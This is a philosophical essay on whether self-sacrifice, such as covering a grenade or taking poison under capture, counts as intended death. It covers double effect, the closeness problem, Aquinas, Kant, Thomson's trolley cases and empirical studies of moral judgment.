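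Jeremy Bentham had earlier used the word almost as broadly but distinguished two kinds of case. As Duff quotes him, a result is directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was one of the "links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional when the person foresaw it as likely, but the prospect was not one of those links. So the captive's death is directly intentional and the soldier's only obliquely so. Lawyers still use the phrase "oblique intention" because they often deal with people who knew that they would kill someone but had another aim, such as collecting insurance money.

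Sidgwick's usage sounds wrong in cases where little is at stake. In one that Duff takes from a judge, a man desperate to leave London boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester, which he dislikes. The judge thought the man clearly intended to go there. Duff replies that if the plane lands at Luton instead, the man has not failed in anything he was trying to do. Similarly, someone who drinks a bottle of whisky may be certain of a hangover without intending one.

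One could still adopt Sidgwick's definition, but one would then need a new word for the difference between the captive and the soldier.

Sidgwick was right, though, that people have to answer for more than they aim at. Duff accounts for this by distinguishing what people intend from what they bring about intentionally. Someone who walks across a snowy lawn knows that he will mark the snow, but people wouldn't normally say that he marks it intentionally unless there was a good reason to leave it unmarked. For Duff, a person intentionally brings about an expected side effect when it was a reason *against* what he did, so that others can fairly ask him to justify it. In that case, the walker intends to cross the lawn "despite" marking the snow.

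The soldier's death is a reason against covering the grenade. On this view, he intends to cover it even though it will kill him, and he brings about his own death intentionally without intending it. This wording is awkward, but it is probably the most accurate description of him.

### The closeness problem

So far the soldier's defense looks good. The trouble is that much less admirable people can use it too. The argument runs as follows.

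1. A person intends only his ends and the means he needs for them, described no more fully than his plan requires.
2. The soldier's plan requires that his body absorb the blast. It does not require that he die.
3. So the soldier does not intend his death.
4. A gunman who shoots a guard through the heart to get past him needs a bullet to pass through the guard's body and stop him. His plan does not require that the guard die.
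5. So the gunman does not intend the guard's death.

Most people accept the third step and are appalled by the fifth, but the reasoning is the same. McMahan (1994) calls the first premise the narrow conception of an intended means in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. On this conception, very few killers intend to kill, because very few plans strictly need anyone to be dead.

Even the terror bomber may be able to deny that he intends to kill civilians. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the bomber needs them only to *seem* dead until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they turned out to have been hiding in deep shelters. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes a similar example from Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and his friends are trapped behind him with the water rising and a stick of dynamite. They might say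 that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought it ridiculous to accept this, but saw that it would be difficult to say where to draw the line.

The problem also affects the tests in the last two subsections. If the captive wakes in her cell the next morning, she has failed, but only because she can then talk. If the poison put her into a coma until her comrades were safe, she would have everything she wanted. That supports her claim that she aimed only at her own silence.

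Foot considered the suggestion that anything very close to what a person aims at counts as part of his aim. This handles the dynamite case, but nobody has found a satisfactory measure of closeness. The suggestion may also condemn people whom defenders of double effect want to protect. In McMahan's example, someone can stop a murderous attacker only by using a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who held that one may kill in self-defense without intending to, would say that the defender intends only to stop the attacker. But if death is so close to the flames that the defender must intend it, it is surely also close enough to a grenade exploding under a soldier's chest that the soldier intends to die.

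Duff tries to give a more exact test. He suggests that two results are inseparable if the first cannot happen without the second, and that anyone who intends the first then intends both. Beheading someone kills him, so an executioner can't claim that he was only testing a new guillotine. For the same reason, Foot's cavers can't deny that they intend to kill. By this test the soldier need not intend to die, because people occasionally survive covering a grenade. Kyle Carpenter, an American Marine, survived one in Afghanistan in 2010 with terrible injuries. But it is hard to see how anyone could absorb a blast at close range without serious injury, so the soldier does intend to be badly hurt. The same goes for the gunman and the guard if there is any chance of surviving the shot. Duff admits that he is uncertain about the whole idea, and that the line may always be somewhat vague.

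In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) proposes a version of double effect that does not require the harm itself to be intended. On this version, an action is harder to justify if the agent means it to affect or involve someone and that person is harmed as a result. Pruss (2020) illustrates the appeal of this view with a doctor who crushes the skull of a fetus to get it through the birth canal. Strictly, the doctor may intend only to make the head smaller. On Quinn's view, this does not matter, because the doctor certainly intends to do *something* to the fetus, and the fetus dies of it. The terror bomber likewise intends his bombs to explode among the civilians. Quinn thought that such agents offensively presume that other people are available for their purposes.

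This was an ingenious move, and its later defenders include Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*. But it covers too much. McMahan points out that a court that summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves him in its business and harms him by restricting his liberty. Quinn answered by applying his principle only where the action would violate someone's rights anyway. McMahan then imagines a nephew who sends his rich uncle out in a storm to roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him, and despite odds of one in a million, it does. Since nobody has a right not to be asked to roll up car windows, Quinn cannot say that the nephew did anything worse than a man who made the same request innocently and with the same result.

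Fischer and colleagues found odd results even where rights are at stake. In their story, a bomb is in a library, next to some valuable books. In one version, a man who wants to save the books asks the unsuspecting Mary to carry the bomb away, and it kills her. In another, he carries it across the library himself and leaves it on the table where Mary is working. Only the first man makes use of her, so on Quinn's view what the second man does should be easier to justify, but it is hard to believe that he behaves any better.

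Quinn's reply creates a problem in the soldier's case. The philosopher Shelly Kagan asks what people would say if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would certainly say that the person who shoved him intended the harm as a means of saving the rest. When the soldier throws himself on the grenade, he uses a body to stop the blast in just the same way. So Quinn can condemn the terror bomber, but the soldier and the captive now look alike, since both involve themselves in something that kills them. The fact that the soldier uses himself may be a strong reason to think his act is permissible, but it has no bearing on whether he intends to die.

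McMahan's own repair is, roughly, that an intended effect on someone is as bad as an intended harm if the agent believes that the effect will be enough, in the circumstances, to cause the harm. This covers the bomber and, with some further clauses, the nephew. It also covers the soldier, who believes that absorbing the blast will be enough to kill him. McMahan allows that some facts, such as the victim's consent, can cancel the objection. That would remove the objection to the soldier's act, but again not because of what he intended.

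One could also accept that the gunman did not intend the guard's death and still call him a murderer. The doctrine of double effect would then forbid very little. A recent survey of the debate, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, argues that the strongest version of the problem is an unsolved dilemma.

Instead of fully solving the puzzle about the soldier, it may be enough to ask whether, as far as the person knew, the death would be the means to what he needed. The captive intends to die, because the poison silences her only by killing her. She would have preferred another way to keep silent, but this was the one she had, and someone who drives to work intends to drive even if he would rather have taken the train. The soldier does not intend to die, because his body stops the blast whether or not he then dies.

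McMahan considers an answer of this kind for the terror bomber, but objects that it may also imply that the person with the flame-thrower intends to kill. That seems to follow only if the attacker stops because he is dead, rather than because he is on fire. A drawback of the answer is that the gunman may not intend the guard's death if the wound stops the guard before it kills him. But the gunman still intends to put a bullet through the guard's heart, and we can easily explain why that is wrong.

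### A near-certain death that the soldier accepts

William Tolhurst and Michael Cholbi think the soldier's death is closer to suicide than this allows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes their argument, he is nearly certain that covering the grenade will kill him. His death does not justify the act, and he would much rather save the others without dying, but he endorses dying in the circumstances he actually faces. They argue that this endorsement is enough for his death to count as intended.

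This is a good answer to people who appeal to the soldier's wish to live. The man in Despair would probably also have preferred relief without dying, but he still chose to die.

It answers the argument from his plan less well. Someone can endorse a whole course of action, including its bad effects, without aiming at each of those effects. The tactical bomber also decides that his raid is worth the deaths he expects, so if endorsing a plan meant intending all its effects, he would intend those deaths just as the terror bomber does. Some critics of double effect would welcome that result, but it is a serious problem for anyone else.

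In Firefighter, the man accepts his risk as fully as the soldier accepts his, but he has a nine in ten chance of getting out. Because his death is not nearly certain, this view correctly implies that he does not intend it. But suppose the fire gets worse, and his chance of dying rises to one in two and then to nineteen in twenty, while he goes on trying, as before, to reach the child and get out. It would be strange if he began to intend his own death at some point along the way. Conversely, McMahan's nephew intends his uncle's death even though the odds against it are a million to one.

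Worse odds can change whether someone acts. Duff suggests that if Barrett had thought the deaths only probable, being certain of them might have stopped him. Similarly, the firefighter might have gone in at odds of one in ten, but not if he had been sure to die. The soldier goes ahead although he is almost sure he will die. This shows how much he is willing to lose, which is important, but it does not make losing it part of his plan.

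The disagreement may be partly about words. What Tolhurst and Cholbi call endorsing a death is close to what Duff calls bringing it about intentionally. Both sides can agree that the death was no accident and that the soldier was not trying to die, but still disagree about whether suicide requires an intended death or only an intentional one.

### The chairman and the environment

Many of these arguments appeal to what people would naturally say. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment suggesting that moral judgment already affects what people say. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and will also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment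 and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it has the predicted effect.

Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the help said that he helped it intentionally. His attitude and his reason for acting were the same in both stories.

Knobe tried a second pair of stories on 42 other people. In both, a lieutenant sends a squad to take a hill without caring how this affects the men's safety. In one story, he knows that the order will move them into the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said that he intentionally put them in danger. In the other, he knows that it will move them out of the line of fire, and 30% said that he intentionally took them out of danger.

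The Many Labs 2 project (2018), in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, replicated the result. It tried the chairman stories on nearly 8,000 people and found a larger difference than Knobe had. Philosophers had noticed the pattern before anyone tested it. In Duff's example, someone opens a factory in an area of high unemployment purely because labor is cheap. Duff says the factory owner does not intentionally benefit the unemployed, but would have been answerable for an equally predictable harm.

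The explanation is much more disputed. Knobe concluded that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman replied that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, and denying that it was intentional would sound like excusing him. Others think people's dislike of him biases their judgment.

The philosopher Edouard Machery suggested instead that people count a side effect as intentional when they see it as a cost that someone accepts for the sake of a benefit. In his experiment, a man cares only about getting the largest smoothie in the shop. When he learns that it now costs a dollar more and buys it anyway, nearly everyone says that he intentionally paid the extra dollar. When he learns instead that it comes in a free commemorative cup, fewer than half say that he intentionally got the cup. Paying a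 dollar is not immoral. If Machery is right, people should also be willing to say that the soldier gave up his life intentionally, however much they admire him.

All this is mainly about the word "intentionally". When Knobe asked in a later study whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, far fewer people said yes, as we would expect if Duff and Bratman are right to separate the two ideas. But moral judgment may affect what people say about intentions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley from a rare wildflower onto a track where it will kill a workman. Some people may say that he intended to kill the workman to spare the flower, yet deny that someone who diverts the trolley to save five people intends to kill the one, even though the workman's death is no more a means in the first case than in the second.

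The same could easily happen with the grenade. A man might cover one with his body to save his stamp collection. He does not want to die, he would use a heavy pack instead if he could reach one, and he would shout for a medic if he survived. His plan has the same structure as the soldier's, so if the soldier does not intend to die, neither does he. But people would probably be much more willing to say that he killed himself on purpose than that the soldier did.

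## Double effect when the person harmed is oneself

The man who covers a grenade to save his stamp collection no more intends to die than the soldier does, but hardly anyone would say that he did right. So a principle about when people may cause a death has to consider more than what they intend. The usual modern version of the doctrine of double effect has four conditions, which the Jesuit Joseph Mangan published in 1949 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In slightly simpler words, someone may do a thing that he expects to have both a good effect and a bad one if

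1. the act itself is good or at least indifferent,
2. he intends the good effect and not the bad one,
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and
4. he has a serious enough reason for permitting the bad effect.

The stamp collector meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because no stamp collection is worth a life. A version in the New Catholic Encyclopedia adds that anyone who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Under that version, the soldier must kick the grenade into a ditch if he can.

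### Aquinas on killing an attacker and killing oneself

Most writers trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense in his *Summa Theologiae*. The article, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, begins with a view Aquinas rejects, Augustine's claim that nobody may kill to save his own life. Augustine, writing more than eight centuries earlier, made an exception for soldiers and public officials, who kill for the sake of others.

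Aquinas replied that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects", of which the agent intends only one. A man who fights back can save his own life and kill his attacker. He does no wrong if he means only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. His account contains the second condition and something like the fourth, but the explicit rule about means came later. Di Nucci (2013), in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, notes that Mangan's wording follows an earlier Latin formula by Gury.

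Aquinas thought that whether someone may intend a death depends partly on their authority. Those with public authority, such as a soldier fighting the enemy, may intend to kill if they do it for the common good and not out of private hatred. Sharifzadeh (2022) notes in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics* that people tend to leave out this part of Aquinas's article.

Aquinas argues in *Summa Theologiae*, two articles before he discusses killing in self-defence, that a person may not kill himself. His reasons are that everything naturally tries to stay alive, that each person belongs to a community that loses by his death, and that life is a gift from God. He also considers the objection that an official who may execute criminals could execute himself if he were one. He replies that nobody has that authority over himself, because no man is his own judge.

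Samson was an awkward case for this view. In the Book of Judges he pulls down a building on himself and a crowd of Philistines, and the Bible later names him among its heroes of faith. In *The City of God*, Augustine excuses him only on the ground that the Holy Spirit had secretly commanded the act. Aquinas repeats this and says the same about some women the Church honors who killed themselves during the persecutions.

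Neither of them says that Samson's death was a side effect, though they could have tried to argue it. His plan needed the roof to fall on the Philistines, and it would have worked just as well if he had survived. But he also prays, "Let me die with the Philistines", which makes him look a little like the man in Despair. And he certainly intended to kill the Philistines, so the doctrine could not have excused everything he did.

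Martyrs fit the doctrine better. A woman who refuses to renounce her faith may be certain that the judge will have her executed, but she wants only to stay faithful, and she would still achieve that if he let her go. Augustine needed some such distinction between accepting death and seeking it. He accused extremists among the Donatists, a rival Christian movement in North Africa, of provoking other people into killing them, and refused to count them as martyrs.

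Double effect also applies to rescuers. Aquinas held that people need not usually risk their own bodies for a neighbor's welfare, but that doing so freely belongs to the perfection of charity. Later Catholic writers could admire the rescuer and the martyr but condemn suicide, because only the person who dies by suicide aims at death.

### The soldier, the captive and Oates

The first condition, that the act be good or indifferent in itself, doesn't settle much, because the result depends on how one describes the act and the condition doesn't help one choose a description. Lying down on top of something is indifferent in itself, and so is walking out of a tent. Taking poison is also indifferent if one describes it as swallowing a liquid, but it fails the condition if one describes it as killing oneself.

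If the soldier aims only to stop the blast, he meets the second condition. The captive doesn't, because she takes the poison in order to die. She could say that she aimed only at silence, but that raises the closeness problem again. Oates's case is complicated by his having hoped not to wake. Someone can be glad of a side effect without aiming at it, and a man in his condition may have walked out mainly for the others and also been relieved that it would soon be over. The New Catholic Encyclopedia says that the agent may permit the bad effect but not "positively will" it, and a strict reader might hold Oates's relief against him. That seems harsh, and mistaken if relief played no part in his decision.

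The third condition separates the soldier from the captive most clearly, since only the captive's death is the means of keeping anyone safe. Oates's death was his means of saving the others only if they would not have marched on while he was alive. Perhaps they needed only to *believe* that he was dead, but in the Antarctic he had no other way to convince them.

All three probably meet the fourth condition. The soldier exchanges one life for several. The captive does the same, and her captors might well have killed her anyway. Oates had the weakest case, since Scott already doubted that the rest could get through. But Oates had very little life left to lose, and a small chance of saving three men may have been reason enough. It doesn't matter here that the three men died, because Oates had to decide based on what he knew. For the same reason, the soldier in Dud meets the condition even though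 there was no danger.

The doctrine therefore permits what the soldier did and forbids what the captive did, while its implication for Oates is unclear. The verdict on the captive is hard to accept, because she may save as many people as the soldier does and probably gives up less. People also honor those who have done what she did. Pierre Brossolette, a leader of the French Resistance, killed himself in German custody in 1944, apparently so that he could not betray anyone, and in 2015 France moved his remains to the Panthéon.

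Defenders of the doctrine could say that the captive deserves little or no blame because of the torture and fear. That reply is humane, but the people who honor Brossolette think he did something admirable, not just excusable.

A milder version of the doctrine is more plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the doctrine need not be absolute. One can hold that causing a harm as a means requires a stronger reason than causing the same harm as a side effect. The captive may then take the poison if enough is at stake. But she would still need a stronger reason than the soldier, perhaps saving four comrades where he need save only two, and it is difficult to see why.

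### Using only oneself

One repair is to say that the rule against using a person as a means applies only to using *other* people. This follows quite naturally from Quinn's view that such use is wrong because the agent treats others as if they were there to serve his purposes. The captive can't treat herself that way, since the purposes are her own.

This exemption allows the captive to take the poison. It also handles the case where somebody else shoves the soldier onto the grenade, because that person uses him without asking, while the soldier who jumps uses only himself. We need not claim that the death is a means in one case and a side effect in the other.

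Some defenders of double effect already rely on something similar. As Sharifzadeh describes it, Joseph Boyle defines intention so narrowly that a man who pushes a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley need not intend to kill him. Boyle says the push is wrong because it goes against the stranger's will. Don Marquis replied that Boyle would let a doctor crush a fetus's skull to save the mother, even though the fetus doesn't agree to that either. Sharifzadeh thinks Boyle can answer this, because the fetus is part of the danger to the mother, while the stranger endangers nobody. But if the stranger jumps by choice, Boyle's objection no longer applies.

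The exemption doesn't cover Samson, who killed many people besides himself, and a captive with young children would still have to consider what her death would do to them. But it seems to permit what the man in Despair did, since he used only himself and saved his squad. People who think suicide is always wrong will reject the exemption for that reason. Others may think that a man in that state can't give the kind of consent that matters. Anyone who had reached him an hour earlier should have tried to help him, and would have been right to ignore his objection that it was his own life.

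### Consent, and duties that nobody can waive

Aquinas states the argument from consent as the first objection to his own view, citing Aristotle. The argument is that murder is wrong because it is an injustice, and no man can do an injustice to himself, so a man who kills himself does no wrong.

Aquinas answers that the injustice is to the community and to God, neither of whom has agreed to it, and that a person who kills himself also fails in the love he owes himself. The argument about God will persuade only people who share Aquinas's beliefs. The community argument doesn't fit the captive well, because the members of her community who are hiding from her captors benefit from what she does.

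Immanuel Kant tried to show, without relying on God or the community, that a person has duties to himself that he can't waive. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he admits that the idea looks contradictory. If I owe something to myself, I can also release myself from it, and a duty I can cancel whenever I like is hardly a duty. He answers by considering a human being both as a creature with desires and as a rational being who is capable of morality and whose worth doesn't depend on what the creature wants. In Kant's view, the creature has no right to dispose of the rational being, and someone who kills himself to reach a goal of his own treats his humanity as a mere means.

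Kant then lists some "casuistical questions", hard cases for the reader to practice on. Is it self-murder to go to certain death to save one's country, as the legendary Roman hero Curtius did? May a man whose ruler has unjustly condemned him to death kill himself before he is executed? Did a man with rabies do wrong if he killed himself for fear of harming others in his madness?

One of Kant's questions is very close to Poison. He asks whether it was wrong for "a great king who died recently", almost certainly Frederick the Great of Prussia, to carry poison when he led his troops into battle. Kant supposes that the king wanted to make sure that, if he were captured, nobody could force him to agree to a ransom that would hurt his country.

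Kant doesn't answer any of these questions. Some readers think he allowed for exceptions, and others think he expected a good student to work out that there were none. His general argument seems to condemn the king. But it is not obvious that the king and the captive treat themselves as *mere* means. Both act for something they care about and have chosen as rational people, whereas Kant usually has in mind someone who ends his life because it has become painful.

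Kant's rule also forbids too much. In the same passage he says that giving or selling a tooth for someone else's mouth is a way of partly murdering oneself. On that view, people who donate a kidney to a stranger do something seriously wrong, though nearly everyone admires them. There may well be a duty not to throw oneself away that nobody can waive. But such a duty would mainly forbid giving up one's life for too little, which the fourth condition already forbids.

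The exemption seems right, then, at least for people who know what they are doing. If so, we don't need to show that the soldier's death was a side effect to conclude that he was free to cover the grenade, because he would have been free to do it even if his plan had required him to die.

### Making someone else pay

In her 2008 paper "Turning the Trolley", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson built an argument on the difference between consenting to one's own death and consenting to someone else's. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In a large online test that Di Nucci cites, about 90% of people said the bystander may turn the trolley, but only about 10% said he may push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. Double effect offers an explanation, since the workman's death is a side effect and the fat man seems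 to serve as a means.

Thomson was largely responsible for making this puzzle famous, but by 2008 she no longer thought the bystander was permitted to turn the trolley. She asks us to imagine that he can let the five die, turn the trolley to the right and kill the workman, or turn it to the left and kill himself.

1. If the bystander can pay for his good deed himself, he may not make someone else pay.
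2. He has no duty to give up his own life for the five.
3. So if he would rather live, he must leave the trolley alone.
4. In the ordinary case, he has no way to turn it on himself. But if he would not have paid the price when he could, he can't decently charge it to the workman.

A bystander who would gladly have died is still not free to turn the trolley, because the workman may not feel the same way and hasn't agreed to die. In a passage Di Nucci quotes, Thomson also criticizes such a bystander, calling willingness to die merely because five others will live "a sign of a serious moral defect". Her example is a man who hears that five strangers need organs and immediately offers all of his. It would be different if the five were his children or friends.

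The soldier can say that, so Thomson would presumably have no complaint about him. But she is too hard on people who die for strangers. The child in Firefighter may well have been a stranger, and nobody would think the man defective for going in. Double effect doesn't explain what is troubling about the organ donor either. The patients need his organs but don't need him to be dead, so if the soldier doesn't intend to die, the donor need not intend to either.

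Thomson treats the driver of the trolley differently from a bystander because a driver who does nothing kills the five, whereas a bystander only lets them die. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, reports that on Thomson's view a driver who can turn the trolley onto himself has a duty to do so. He would then owe it to the five to give up his life.

Several philosophers have objected to Thomson's argument about the bystander. In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) imagines someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives. He can hardly feel entitled to blacken anyone else's toenail, but he should still do it if the five will otherwise die. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft may be a hypocrite if he introduces one, but whether the country should have a draft depends on what it needs. Shaver concludes that Thomson has shown something about the bystander's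 character but nothing about what he may do.

Thomson could reply that everyone has a duty to give up a toenail to save five people, and nobody has a duty to give up his life. Kamm's examples answer this reply. In one, someone may put a shield around the five even if he knows that the trolley will bounce off it and kill another person, and even if he would not have done so if the trolley were going to bounce toward him. In another, someone with a spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people rather than to one, although he would not have had to drown to save the five himself. Kamm thinks Thomson has confused imposing a loss on someone with demanding that he volunteer for it. She adds that the workman need not accept the loss, and may send the trolley back if he can.

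Thomson might say that the life preserver is a case of letting someone die and that killing is worse. That may be so, but then the argument rests on the difference between killing and letting die, and what the bystander would do to himself no longer matters. Shaver makes a similar complaint about Thomson's appeal to the workman's consent, which doesn't depend on the three-way choice. He points out that everyone knew from the start that the workman hadn't agreed, and that most people still thought the bystander could turn the trolley.

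These objections seem to defeat Thomson's argument as it stands. They do not defeat the more modest idea behind it, that the freedom to give up one's own life does not permit one to give up anyone else's, and the exemption requires only that idea.

### What people say about themselves and others

In a 2011 study, Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser gave visitors to an online test of moral judgment a version of Thomson's three-way choice. A man called Jesse has his foot stuck in the left-hand track, one person is walking on the right-hand track, and five are on the main one. Di Nucci reports that 43% said Jesse should turn the trolley onto the person on the right-hand track, 38% said he should turn it onto himself, and 19% said he should do nothing. When the story was about "you" instead of Jesse, the figures were 48%, 34% and 18%.

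Huebner and Hauser took this as evidence against Thomson, who would have expected far more people to leave the trolley alone. They also found that religious people were more willing to give up their own lives. Remarkably many people said they would die for five strangers, though they were only answering a question on a screen.

Di Nucci thought they had asked the wrong question, because Thomson wanted her three-way case to change people's minds about the ordinary one. In December 2011 he surveyed 152 people online, varying which case they saw first. Of the 45 who saw the ordinary case first, 67% said they should turn the trolley. Only 39% of the 75 who had first considered turning it onto themselves said so in the ordinary case. A third group of 32 first saw a three-way choice with a stranger on each side track, and 56% then said they should turn the trolley in the ordinary case.

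Di Nucci calls the results overwhelming, and they suggest that the usual answer is less firm than people think. But as he admits in a footnote, the difference between the second group and the third was not statistically significant, so the effect may not come from self-sacrifice in particular. Of those who saw Thomson's case first, half chose to do nothing in it, and some of them may have repeated that answer. He also asked what people *should* do, which is not quite the same as what they are permitted to do.

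Both studies used a trolley case with a switch. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, compared the switch case with the footbridge case, where someone's body has to stop the trolley. The footbridge case is closer to the grenade case. Some of Huebner and Hauser's participants had already thought of jumping, and one wrote, "I'd jump in front, I weigh 220".

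In the first of the three studies, 122 students, 98 in India and 24 in the United States, rated four stories from 1 (complete disapproval) to 6 (complete approval).

| Average approval, 1 to 6 | Sacrificing oneself | Sacrificing another person |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley with a switch | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Stopping the trolley with a body | 3.78 | 3.31 |

People approved less of a plan that used another person's body than of one that merely put him in the trolley's path. This distinction made almost no difference when the person harmed was the one carrying out the plan. This pattern fits the idea that people accept the exemption for using oneself, but the effect was modest and all the average ratings were near the middle of the scale.

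The second study asked 422 students, most of them in Iran, to judge sacrifices in seven kinds of situation on a scale from −3 to 3. Sacrificing oneself got an average rating of 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14, and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. So people were not simply admiring whoever gave up the most. A mother who gives up her child to save others may suffer more than if she had died herself, but the child hasn't agreed to be sacrificed.

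The third study fits the exemption less well. In it, 186 people in the United States and India saw a drawing and read a short description of someone who had either jumped off the footbridge or pushed another man. When the story and picture were from the participant's own point of view, participants rated jumping 4.44 out of 6 and pushing 3.47. When the story and picture were about a third person, the ratings did not differ reliably. If people thought that everyone is free to give up his own life, they should have rated jumping higher in both versions.

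The wording of the question matters as well. *Sacrificing Oneself or Another* (Bahník, Efendic and Vranka, 2020) reports three experiments on stories in which the death is a side effect. In one story, a sailor can release a hatch to let air reach the rest of a submarine's crew, but the hatch will crush either him or a crewmate. In the first two experiments, with 198 German speakers and 273 Americans, people were less likely to call it *wrong* to sacrifice themselves than to sacrifice someone else, but their answers showed no such difference when the question was whether they *should* do it. In the third experiment, with 1,578 applicants to Czech universities, people on the whole approved slightly more of sacrificing someone else.

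These results are less contradictory than they look. If the captive is free to take the poison but has no duty to, taking it is not wrong, but it would be odd to tell her she should. *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Swann, Gómez and colleagues, 2014) likewise observes that most people see virtue in dying to save others but few endorse doing it.

None of these experiments tested whether it matters that a person intends to die. Unlike the captive, nobody in these stories has to die for the plan to work. The man who jumps in front of the trolley is in the same position as the soldier, because his weight stops it whether or not he survives. The man who turns the trolley onto himself does not help the five by being in its way.

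People may also fill in a motive when the story doesn't give one. In *Morally motivated?*, Bigman, Gray and Choshen-Hillel (2025) report six studies with 3,931 participants, which found that people judge someone better for accepting a personal cost because they take it as a sign that he means well. The cost made no difference when his motive was plainly immoral. So participants who approved of the man who jumps probably assumed that he did it for the five, and they might have judged a man who was waiting for a reason to die differently. In a direct test, researchers would give the soldier and the captive the same motive and the same number of comrades to save, and ask participants whether either did anything wrong.

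## Whether the agent's aim decides permissibility or only praise

If people may use themselves as a means, the soldier was permitted to cover the grenade whether or not he intended to die. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon reach the same conclusion without that premise, because they think a person's intentions have almost no bearing on what he may do to himself or anyone else.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks us whether he may. A believer in double effect seems to have to answer that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children to terrorize the enemy. Thomson calls this "a queer performance", since the pilot would have to settle the question by examining his own intentions rather than the circumstances of the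 bombing.

Her other example is a man called Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her, because she needs it to live. He would be gravely at fault for trying to kill her, but in Thomson's view that is a separate matter. A person can be at fault for doing something permissible, just as he can do something wrong and have a complete excuse. Thomson thinks intention matters only because it can put someone at fault, so if fault doesn't settle what he may do, intention doesn't either.

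Thomson allows that someone could keep double effect as a doctrine about fault. It would then have no bearing on what anyone may do.

### Deciding and criticizing

Scanlon agrees about the pilot. In *Intention and Permissibility*, by Scanlon and Dancy, he argues that so many people have thought otherwise because they confuse using a principle to decide what to do with using it to criticize how someone decided.

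Suppose a man breaks a promise because doing so will make him money. Looking back, we might say that he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked us beforehand why he had to keep his promise, we would have said that he had promised, not that he would be breaking it for money. His greed is a fault in how he decided, but the act was wrong because of the promise.

Scanlon applies the same reasoning to the two bombers. In war, people may use deadly force for a military purpose if they take care to spare civilians and the expected deaths are proportionate. Destroying a munitions factory is such a purpose, but frightening the public is not, even if it would end the war sooner. A terror raid is therefore wrong because nothing justifies it. A raid that destroys the factory and also demoralizes the country is permissible if destroying the factory would be enough to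 justify it, whatever the pilot hopes to achieve.

Scanlon's view differs slightly from Thomson's, which separates judging an act from judging the person who does it. Holton (2017) explains in *We don't torture* that Scanlon separates the act from the *decision* because he worries that a good person with good motives can still make a morally bad decision.

Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, accepts that intentions sometimes matter. If a man is telling a close friend how he plans to win an election, and she secretly means to run for the same post, she ought to stop him. If she doesn't, she wrongs him by letting him talk under a false impression, and her ambition matters only because he would have kept quiet if he had known about it. Scanlon also allows that an intention can be a sign of what someone will do next. A man who breaks a promise to hurt somebody may well go on to hurt her in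 other ways. Markoč (2016) defends much the same position, arguing that what people intend may show whether they deserve praise or blame but is never in itself a reason why they may or may not act.

### Replies on behalf of intention

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, answers that hardly anyone has ever thought people should find out what is permissible by inspecting their own intentions. A conscientious pilot has no settled intention to inspect until he has decided whether he may drop the bombs. There is nothing odd about telling a terror bomber, who does have a settled intention, that he may not drop them *for that reason*.

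McMahan's reply about Alfred is similar. Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not in order to kill her. If he is unwilling to give it with any other aim, that is his own failing and can't make it permissible to give it in order to kill her. McMahan admits that Alfred's mistake about the medicine complicates the case, since what someone may do can depend on his beliefs, his evidence, or the facts. *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* likewise argues that the best-known cases against the relevance of intention to permissibility have confounding factors.

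In a case of Scanlon's that involves no mistake, a woman saves a dying man she hates because his heir is her political rival and would spend the inheritance on his campaign. It would be absurd to say that she may not save him. McMahan agrees, but he thinks those who believe intention affects permissibility can agree too, because saving a life to keep money from a rival is not wrong. People need only avoid *wrongful* reasons and don't have to act on the best ones, just as someone who refrains from stealing only because he fears prison does nothing wrong.

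Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to what a person can choose, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. McMahan replies with the case of a man who could save a stranger while giving up almost nothing, but who would gain nothing by it and isn't moved by her need. If he can't choose to be moved by her need, and has no other reason to act, then on Scanlon's view he can't choose to save her, so it can't be wrong to let her die, which is surely false. The reply seems to defeat this argument, but it doesn't affect the simpler point about the promise.

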